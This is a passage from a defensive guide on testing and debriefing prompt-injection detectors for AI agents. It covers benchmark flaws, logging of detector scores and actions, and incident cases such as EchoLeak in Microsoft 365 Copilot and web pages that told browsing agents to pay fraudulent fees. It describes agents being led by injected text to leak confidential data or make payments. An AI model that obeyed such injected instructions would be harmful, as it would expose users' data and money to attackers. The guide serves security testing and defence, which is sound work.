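Some recorded attack successes are not caused by the injected text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found an extreme case in Agent Security Bench, a set of two-stage tool tasks. The benchmark adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even when the agent did not choose it, and counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent select its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, so a detector that screens text could not have prevented most of the original successes.

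The researchers object to how AgentDojo handles the user's task. Some of its attacks overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent cannot finish the task even if it ignores the attack. Some of its checks are also too strict. One requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so it fails an agent that sends the right summary along with an unnecessary second message. After the researchers corrected such problems, task completion under attack with no defence rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

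They also criticise InjecAgent for not measuring task completion, and recommend that future security evaluations use neither InjecAgent nor Agent Security Bench. This is good advice for comparing guarded agents, because a defence that stopped an agent from doing anything would get a perfect score on InjecAgent. InjecAgent's saved tool responses can still be used to test a detector, since that test involves no agent. The faults in AgentDojo affect runs both with and without a detector, so they distort comparisons between the two less than they distort the absolute rates.

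Deciding whether an agent complied is another source of error. *INFUSE* scored each run with a program that checked for evidence such as altered files or stolen credentials, and with an LLM judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions. The two disagreed on about 11% of runs, and the researchers inspected 50 of these disagreements. When only the judge reported a successful attack, the agent had usually begun to follow the injection without finishing. When only the program did, the agent had usually taken an action that matched the attack but that it would have taken anyway.

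People also labelled 219 of the runs. The researchers had picked about half of these because LLM judges disagreed on them. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied. A majority vote of three judges from different companies agreed with people much more closely. A tester who relies on a single judge should check a sample by hand, especially of runs the judge marked as safe.

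### One record for each attack

Recording detection, enforcement and outcome separately makes it possible to answer these questions later. *INFUSE* identifies each run by its model, task, attack, random seed and defence, and logs the type of source for everything the agent reads. A guardrail test also needs to record the detector's verdict and how the system responded to it. The last column of the table below shows a complete, invented record.

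| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case and attack family | A case number, the attacker's goal and the style of wording | Case 17; send data to an outsider; plain request |
| Run | The model, the random seed and the active protections | Model A; seed 3; detector without blocking, permission check on |
| Channel | The text's route into the context | Tool output |
| Source | The tool, the field and who can write to it | Calendar tool; event description; anyone who can send an invitation |
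| Inspected | Yes, partly, no, check failed, or agent never retrieved the text | Yes, the whole text |
| Detector version | The detector's name, version and settings | Detector B, version 2.1 |
| Score | The detector's number, before any rounding | 0.83 |
| Threshold | The threshold in force during the run | 0.70 |
| Decision | Flagged or passed | Flagged |
| Action taken | What the system did with the text | None; the agent received it unchanged |
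| Agent's behaviour | What the agent did after that | Tried to email the attendee list to the outsider |
| Final outcome | Whether the attack and the user's task succeeded, and what stopped the attack | Attack failed because the permission check refused the email; user's task completed |

In case 17, the detector recognised the injection, but the agent still received the text and followed it, and the permission check stopped the email. In a table of attack success rates, this would look like a success for the guardrail. If the operator later removed the permission check because "the detector catches these", the next such attack would succeed.

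The final outcome should follow from the other fields. If the agent never retrieved the text, the case tested none of the protections, so the tester should exclude it from the detection rate and report the number of such cases separately. If the system removed the text before the model received it, the detector stopped that attempt, though only the paired run can show whether the attempt would have worked. If the model received the text but didn't follow its instructions, the model stopped the attack. If the attack succeeded, "no" under "inspected" means an uninspected miss, a pass means a classifier miss, and a flag followed by no action means an unenforced detection.

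One attack can appear in several tool outputs, for instance when an agent lists its calendar events and then opens one. Each output needs its own record under the same case number, because the detector may flag the attack in the single event but miss it in the longer list, and one miss may be enough for the attack to succeed.

Recording the classifier's score along with its decision lets the tester see which outputs a different threshold would have flagged. It does not show how the agent would have behaved under that threshold, because blocking one output can change what the agent does afterwards. The record can refer to a protected copy of the attack instead of including its text, which lets the tester share the records without spreading working attacks.

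### Flags that stop nothing

Several commercial guardrails can report an attack without blocking it, so a log with only one result field may not show whether a detected attack was blocked. Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns two values, "detected" and "filtered". In its documentation's example response, "detected" is true and "filtered" is false, which means the service recognised an attack and let it through. Operators choose this behaviour by setting a guardrail to "annotate" instead of "block".

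Microsoft suggests switching from "block" to "annotate" as one remedy for false positives. This prevents false alarms from interrupting users, but it also stops the filter from blocking the attacks it correctly detects. A dashboard that counts only "detected" values would look the same before and after the change. A tester should record both "detected" and "filtered" for every case and treat "detected: true, filtered: false" as a system failure unless blocking was deliberately turned off for the run.

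AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced a similar option for previewing a guardrail's results before deployment. An example in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows a filter result with "detected" set to true and the action set to "NONE". For prompt attacks, AWS labels the setting "Detect (no action)". This mode suits the first half of a paired run because it records the detector's result while the agent behaves as if it had no guardrail.

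AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists only two possible values for the action field, "BLOCKED" and "NONE". "NONE" can therefore mean either that the filter found nothing or that it found an attack and did not block it. The separate "detected" field shows which, but AWS lists it as optional, so the tester should check that the log contains it.

"Blocked" can mean that a guardrail rejected one item or halted the whole run. When a check in OpenAI's guardrails library finds a problem with a tool call or its output, it rejects that item by default, and the agent continues. With another setting, according to OpenAI, the library raises an error and halts the run. Halting ends both the attack and the user's task. If the check only rejects the item, the agent may finish the task, but it may also encounter the same injection through another tool. The record should name the action, such as "output replaced"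 or "run halted", so that the tester can compare how each affects the final outcome.

### Recording checks that pass

If a log records only alarms, testers can't tell why an attack is missing from it. The detector may have classified the text as safe, which calls for a better detector or threshold. The text may have arrived through a channel the detector isn't connected to, in which case that channel needs to be connected. Or the check may have crashed, which calls for a more reliable service.

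Some products omit results for content they didn't flag unless the developer requests them. Bedrock's ApplyGuardrail call, which checks text without calling a model, returns only detected content by default. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* explains that setting the output scope to "FULL" adds entries for checks that detected nothing. A tester who keeps the default can log the call but won't have the individual filters' results for the attacks that got through.

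OpenAI's library returns a result even when its injection check finds nothing wrong. The check compares the agent's tool calls and their outputs with the user's request. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives an example in which an agent calls a weather tool. The check's result includes a "flagged" value of false, a confidence of 0.1, a description of the call and an empty evidence field. The example in an older version of the page also includes the threshold, 0.7, and the user's goal. Both are worth storing, because a confidence of 0.65 would fall just below that threshold but be flagged at 0.6, and a reviewer needs the user's goal to judge whether the tool call was reasonable.

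A check may return a result that is never saved, so the tester should run one harmless task and look for its entry in the log. The entry should explicitly record that the check passed. The security company Mend's event format does this with an action field that can be "allow", "block", "alert", "obfuscate" or "error".

The "error" value matters because a check that fails to run has neither passed nor flagged the text. OpenAI treats such failures separately from safety violations, and developers can set an option that raises an exception when a check fails to run. If an application records these failures as passes, attacks that the detector never processed will appear in the log as attacks it missed.

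Suppose a log contains flags for 60 of 100 attacks and nothing for the other 40. The detection rate appears to be 60%. Full records might show that the detector missed 15 of the 40, that 20 came through a channel it does not inspect, and that it crashed on the remaining 5. In that case, the detector caught 60 of the 75 attacks it processed, or 80%.

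## Using the results in monitoring and incident debriefs

Of the 40 unflagged attacks in the last example, the detector misclassified 15, never received 20 and crashed on 5. Retraining it until it caught all 15 misclassified attacks would raise the number caught from 60 to 75. Connecting it to the channel that carried the 20 attacks it never received would raise the number to about 76 without retraining, because it would catch about 16 of them at its current 80% detection rate. An operator who knew only that 40 attacks went unflagged could easily choose retraining, which would be slower and less effective.

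### Matching the repair to the failure

| Failure | Repair | Side effect to check |
|---|---|---|
| Uninspected miss | Add an inspection point for the channel | False alarms on text the detector never used to receive |
| Classifier miss | Add the attack and variants of it to the test set, then adjust, retrain or replace the detector | Changed scores on everything else |
| Unenforced detection | Change the configuration so that a flag stops the text or the action | False alarms that now interrupt tasks |

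After an uninspected miss, the tester should run the detector on the saved text before anyone builds the new inspection point. If the detector passes the text, the attack would have got through even with the inspection point in place, so the operator needs a better detector as well.

After a classifier misses an attack, the recorded score helps the operator choose a repair. Suppose the attack scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.70. Lowering the threshold would catch it, and the tester can count how many of the agent's harmless outputs score between the two values. If 0.5% of 10,000 daily outputs do, the change adds 50 false alarms a day. No usable threshold would catch an attack that scored 0.02, so the operator needs to retrain the detector on new examples or replace it. Retraining may not help if the text is harmful only because of the user's task. In that case, the operator needs a detector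 that receives the user's request, or a permission check on the action itself. After any retraining, the tester should repeat the full test, including the benign texts.

When a guardrail flags an injection but nothing blocks it, the failure is usually the easiest kind to fix, often by changing a single setting. But while a guardrail only logs its flags, false alarms don't interrupt any tasks, so the operator may not know how common they are. Reviewing a month of logged flags before turning on blocking shows roughly how many tasks it would interrupt. If the flag arrived after the agent had acted, the agent program has to be changed to wait for the guardrail's verdict before acting.

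### Turning missed attacks into regression tests

A regression test reruns a previously failed case after every change to the system, to check that the repair still works. For a missed injection, the tester saves the attack in its original record, the user's request and the expected result at each stage. The text should reach the detector, the score should exceed the threshold, the system should withhold the text, and the agent should not carry out the attacker's goal. If the test checks only the last stage and the operator switches to a model that ignores this injection, the test will keep passing even if a software update has disconnected the detector.

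As in the original test data, each case also needs a benign counterpart, which is the same record with ordinary text in place of the attack. The tester should run the whole set after any update to the detector, the model, the guardrail library or a tool.

Developers will also want to train the detector on the attacks it missed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends using material from incidents in later training. This is sensible, but once the detector has been trained on an attack, developers can no longer use that attack to test whether it recognises new ones.

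Suppose an operator has 30 missed attacks, three from each of ten incidents. The developers retrain the detector on the 18 attacks from six incidents and hold out the other 12. The new version catches all 18 training attacks and 4 of the 12 held-out ones. The 33% catch rate on the held-out attacks is a better guide to the next incident than the 73% rate across all 30. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 33% figure runs from 14% to 61%.

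All the attacks from one incident should go on the same side of the split, since they are likely to share wording and format. Even then, the reserved attacks may resemble the training data, as they did in Liu's test of PIGuard on BIPIA.

Reserved cases also become less useful with repeated use. If developers try five versions of a detector and keep the one that does best on the reserved attacks, they have fitted their choice to those attacks. The operator can then move the old cases into training and reserve newer ones. CoSAI advises tracking which user inputs enter training data, and the same tracking would show whether a reserved attack had entered that data through ordinary logs.

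### Monitoring when the detector raises no flag

Regression tests cover only the misses that someone has noticed. CoSAI's sample procedure for prompt injection scans user inputs, retrieved documents and agent configuration, and ends if the scan finds nothing. An operator who follows it will investigate a classifier miss only if some other signal prompts them to.

The agent's actions can supply that signal. One useful rule raises an alert when an agent reads text that an outsider could have written and then sends data to a destination that appears in neither the user's request nor the agent's past traffic. The channel inventory already lists the sources outsiders can write to.

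Alerting only on tasks that meet both conditions keeps the number of alerts manageable. For example, a hypothetical agent carries out 10,000 tasks a day, reads outsiders' text in 3,000 of them and sends data to a new destination in 200. If the two conditions were unrelated, about 60 tasks a day would meet both. The real number could be higher, because answering a new customer's email legitimately involves both.

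Microsoft has published two accounts of this kind of monitoring, both built around security products it sells. The first covers agents made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft says that before each action, the agent sends Microsoft Defender the planned action's parameters, the outputs of earlier steps and information about the user, and Defender then allows or blocks the action. Administrators can find each block in an activity log, and the security team receives an alert.

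The scenarios in this account show that the timing of a block matters. In one, an agent that processes invoices receives an email with hidden instructions, and Defender blocks its search for unrelated confidential information before the search starts. In another, the instructions are in a shared document, and Defender blocks the outgoing email only after the agent has read a confidential file. No data leaves in either case, but the second agent still has the file's contents in its context, so the operator should end that session. Microsoft describes the scenarios as inspired by observed and emerging techniques and gives no detection or false-positive rates, so they illustrate the design but don't show how well it works.

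The second account, from Microsoft's incident response team, describes a harder case. A finance agent uses an approved tool from another company to validate suppliers' bank details. After the developer changes the tool's description, the agent starts sending invoice records along with its validation requests. Microsoft points out that every step looks legitimate because the tool is approved, the agent uses the analyst's permissions, and the data goes to an already permitted server.

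An alert for new destinations would miss this leak, because the agent contacts only a server it has used before. Microsoft also recommends alerts for expanded parameters and unusual queries, which are more likely to catch it because a request that normally carries one supplier's details now carries dozens of invoices. Requiring a review whenever a tool's description changes would catch the problem earlier. The operator also needs logs from the tool's server to correlate events across the whole sequence, but if another company runs that server, it may not provide them.

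### Attacks reported in 2026

Most public data on real attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns aimed at web-browsing agents. One used a site that posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence with cryptocurrency. The other used a site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service and tried to make agents treat it as genuine. Both hid their instructions in parts of the page that human visitors do not see.

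Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four of them made the fraudulent payment. In the second test, two models accepted the fake site as legitimate, but neither did once the agent had the genuine site for comparison. These sandbox results show that the pages could work, but not how many agents outside the sandbox visited them or paid. A tester can still use the finding by checking that the detector receives the same version of a web page as the model, including its metadata and hidden text.

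The *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) from Check Point Research, another security vendor, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, or one for every 78,000 addresses. Some came from marketers and website owners who wanted AI tools to favour their products. At that rate, a detector that catches 80% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages would raise about a thousand false alarms for each injection it caught. But agents do not visit pages at random, and the attackers in Zscaler's report had pushed their sites up the search rankings, so an agent may meet injections more often than once in 78,000 pages.

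Check Point Research says that detections of long malicious texts by Check Point's own products rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts, while detections of short ones stayed broadly stable. It reads the rise as a sign of more indirect injection, because attacks inside documents and web pages tend to be longer.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since Check Point infers the channel from the length of the text. Check Point also says that agents were processing more long documents over this period. If long texts became a larger share of all prompts, detections in long texts would too, even if attacks on each document were no more common. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would also produce a 1% flag rate on entirely harmless traffic.

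### Why detection counts cannot reveal missed attacks

The share of texts that a detector flags, *q*, depends on the share that contain an attack, π, as well as on the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*:

q = πd + (1 − π)f

An operator can observe *q*, but the same value fits very different situations. In each row below, the detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 texts.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
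|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| 40% | 0.2% | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 200 |

If the operator investigates every alarm, they can easily identify the situation with no attacks. They still can't tell the other two apart, because both produce 800 real alarms and 200 false ones, and the 1,000 additional missed attacks trigger no alarms. For the same reason, a fall in detections could mean that attackers have given up or that they have switched to attacks the detector misses.

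Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of how common attacks are:

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

This works only if *d* and *f* are accurate for current traffic. A detection rate measured on last year's test set may be far too high for this year's attacks.

To learn what the detector missed, the operator has to examine texts that it passed. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 36 attacks if the detector had missed 1,200, and about six if it had missed 200. If reviewers found none, the operator could be 95% confident that attacks made up no more than about 0.1% of the passed texts. Random sampling fails when attacks are very rare. If one text in 78,000 were an attack, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly contain none, so reviewers would do better to start with texts that an agent read shortly before an unusual action.

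### The debrief, step by step

When an alert or a complaint suggests that an injection succeeded, investigators first reconstruct the full context the agent read at every step, including tool outputs and stored memory. They should copy this material before anyone resets the agent, because clearing its memory may stop the attack but also destroy the evidence. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks and advises operators to plan in advance how to contain the system during that time.

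Many operators will find that the logs do not exist. Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that its customers lack records such as prompts, model versions and traces of agents' decisions, and that nobody can recover what the system did not collect before the incident.

Investigators may also have to search further back than the session in which the harm occurred. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stores text from a web page as a fact and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. The log of the later task would show only the stored note, so investigators would need to know when the agent wrote the note and what it had just read.

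Next, the investigators can find the channel by working backwards from the harmful action. If the agent emailed a stranger, they look for the earliest text in the context that contains the stranger's address, then trace that text to the tool and field that supplied it. To check that they have the right text, they can remove it and rerun the task on an isolated copy of the system. Kim and colleagues' comparison of action probabilities does this more precisely, if the operator has access to those probabilities.

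The investigators then check whether the guardrail inspected that text. They need the detector's log, since the documentation describes only what should have happened. Without a log, they can repeat the planted-text test from the channel inventory, using the software versions and settings from the day of the incident. If the guardrail flags the planted text, it probably inspected the attack too, though an outage at the time could have left the attack unchecked.

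If the detector processed the text, investigators recover its score, the threshold and the action that followed. If the log lacks a score, they can run the same version of the detector on the saved text and mark the result as recalculated. They can then classify the failure and choose the repair.

Finally, the investigators replay the case. They should start with the unrepaired system, because if the attack no longer works there, its failure after the repair doesn't show that the repair worked. CoSAI notes that a model generally gives different outputs even for identical inputs, so one replay of the agent is not enough. If an attack succeeds in 20% of runs, it will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), even without a repair. Fourteen runs bring that chance below 5%. The detector's score should vary much less, and the investigators can check it separately. Once the repair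 works, they add the case to the regression set.

Incident logs contain the attack, so using a language model to search them exposes the model to it. CoSAI warns that AI-based forensic tools can become targets and suggests running them in an isolated environment. It also recommends reviewing the incident within one to two weeks of resolving it and focusing on faults in the system rather than on blame.

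### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is one of the best-documented cases of indirect injection in a commercial product. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found that an email from an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, disclose a user's confidential data without the user clicking anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

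GCVE's official entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It lists exploitation as "none" and gives severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The entry doesn't identify the channel or the detector, so it doesn't provide enough information to choose a repair.

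The table applies the debrief to the public accounts.

| Step | What the accounts establish | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What Copilot read | An outsider's email, along with the user's own data | The complete context from a run |
| Channel | Retrieval, as Copilot gathered material to answer its user | Microsoft's results for other channels, such as shared files |
| Inspection | Copilot had a classifier for indirect injection, and the email got past it | A log of the exact text the classifier received |
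| Score and action | The classifier did not stop the email | The score, the threshold and the classifier's version |
| Replay | Microsoft deployed a fix | The outcome of replaying the attack against the repaired classifier |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also attributes the flaw to retrieval, which Aim Labs considered a typical weakness of assistants with this design. Reddy and Gujral write that the prompt-injection filter missed the email's hidden instructions, which suggests that the classifier inspected the email and failed to flag it. This is probably right, but their analysis relies on Aim Labs' disclosure. Only Microsoft's logs could rule out that the classifier never inspected the email, or that it flagged the email and nothing blocked it.

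Without the email's score, readers can't tell how badly the classifier failed. If the score was just below the threshold, a small adjustment might have been enough, but a score near zero would mean a serious blind spot that customers of similar classifiers would want to know about. Copilot also filtered links in its replies and restricted which sites its interface could contact. The leak required all of these protections to fail, so Microsoft could have fixed the vulnerability without improving the classifier. Reddy and Gujral mention reports of new options to limit Copilot's use of external messages, which would work whether or not the classifier recognised the attack.

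Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit in their title, which is accurate in the sense that it worked on a widely used product. But it was a demonstration by researchers, with no known victims. Microsoft said it found no evidence of misuse, which is reassuring only to the extent that its logs would have shown it, and the public accounts do not describe those logs.

### What guidance asks incident records to contain

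CoSAI gives the most detailed list of log fields: the time, the identity of the user or program, the prompt, the model's output and version, the retrieved documents, the tool calls, and an identifier that links the steps of one session. These fields would support the first two steps of a debrief fairly well, although the list has no separate entry for what a tool returned and no entry for a detector's score, threshold or action. Its "confidence score" refers to the model's confidence in its own output. CoSAI recommends recording guardrail events as incident findings, but an attack that the detector let through would produce no such event.

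OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, comes closer to what a guardrail debrief needs. Its *Input threats* recommends logging the input and any preprocessing, the detection signals triggered, errors, and filtering or blocking actions. Because detection signals and blocking actions have separate fields, investigators can tell when a detection did not lead to filtering or blocking. However, the field for triggered signals would be empty both when a classifier missed an attack and when no classifier inspected it, so operators should also log checks that found nothing. OWASP also recommends tamper-evident logs, which let investigators verify that nobody has altered the records since the incident.

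The US standards agency NIST is still adapting its incident guidance to attacks on AI. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon classed prompt injection as a cybersecurity incident and set out plans to update the agency's response practices (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). Nelson asked which real incidents should motivate the new guidance (*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Detailed public debriefs would help answer that question. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, open for comment until 18 December.

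*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, issued jointly by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include collecting and retaining evidence and validating the monitors themselves, both of which are useful after an injection. But the document defines an incident as an action that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, which excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's injected instructions. An operator who used that definition to decide which events to record would leave out the attacks that a guardrail is meant to stop.

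MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, gives organisations common names for those techniques so that they can compare incidents. CoSAI recommends submitting cases to it after removing personal data. An ATLAS label describes what the attacker did, but the same technique can succeed through any of the three guardrail failures, so the record should also state the channel and which failure occurred.
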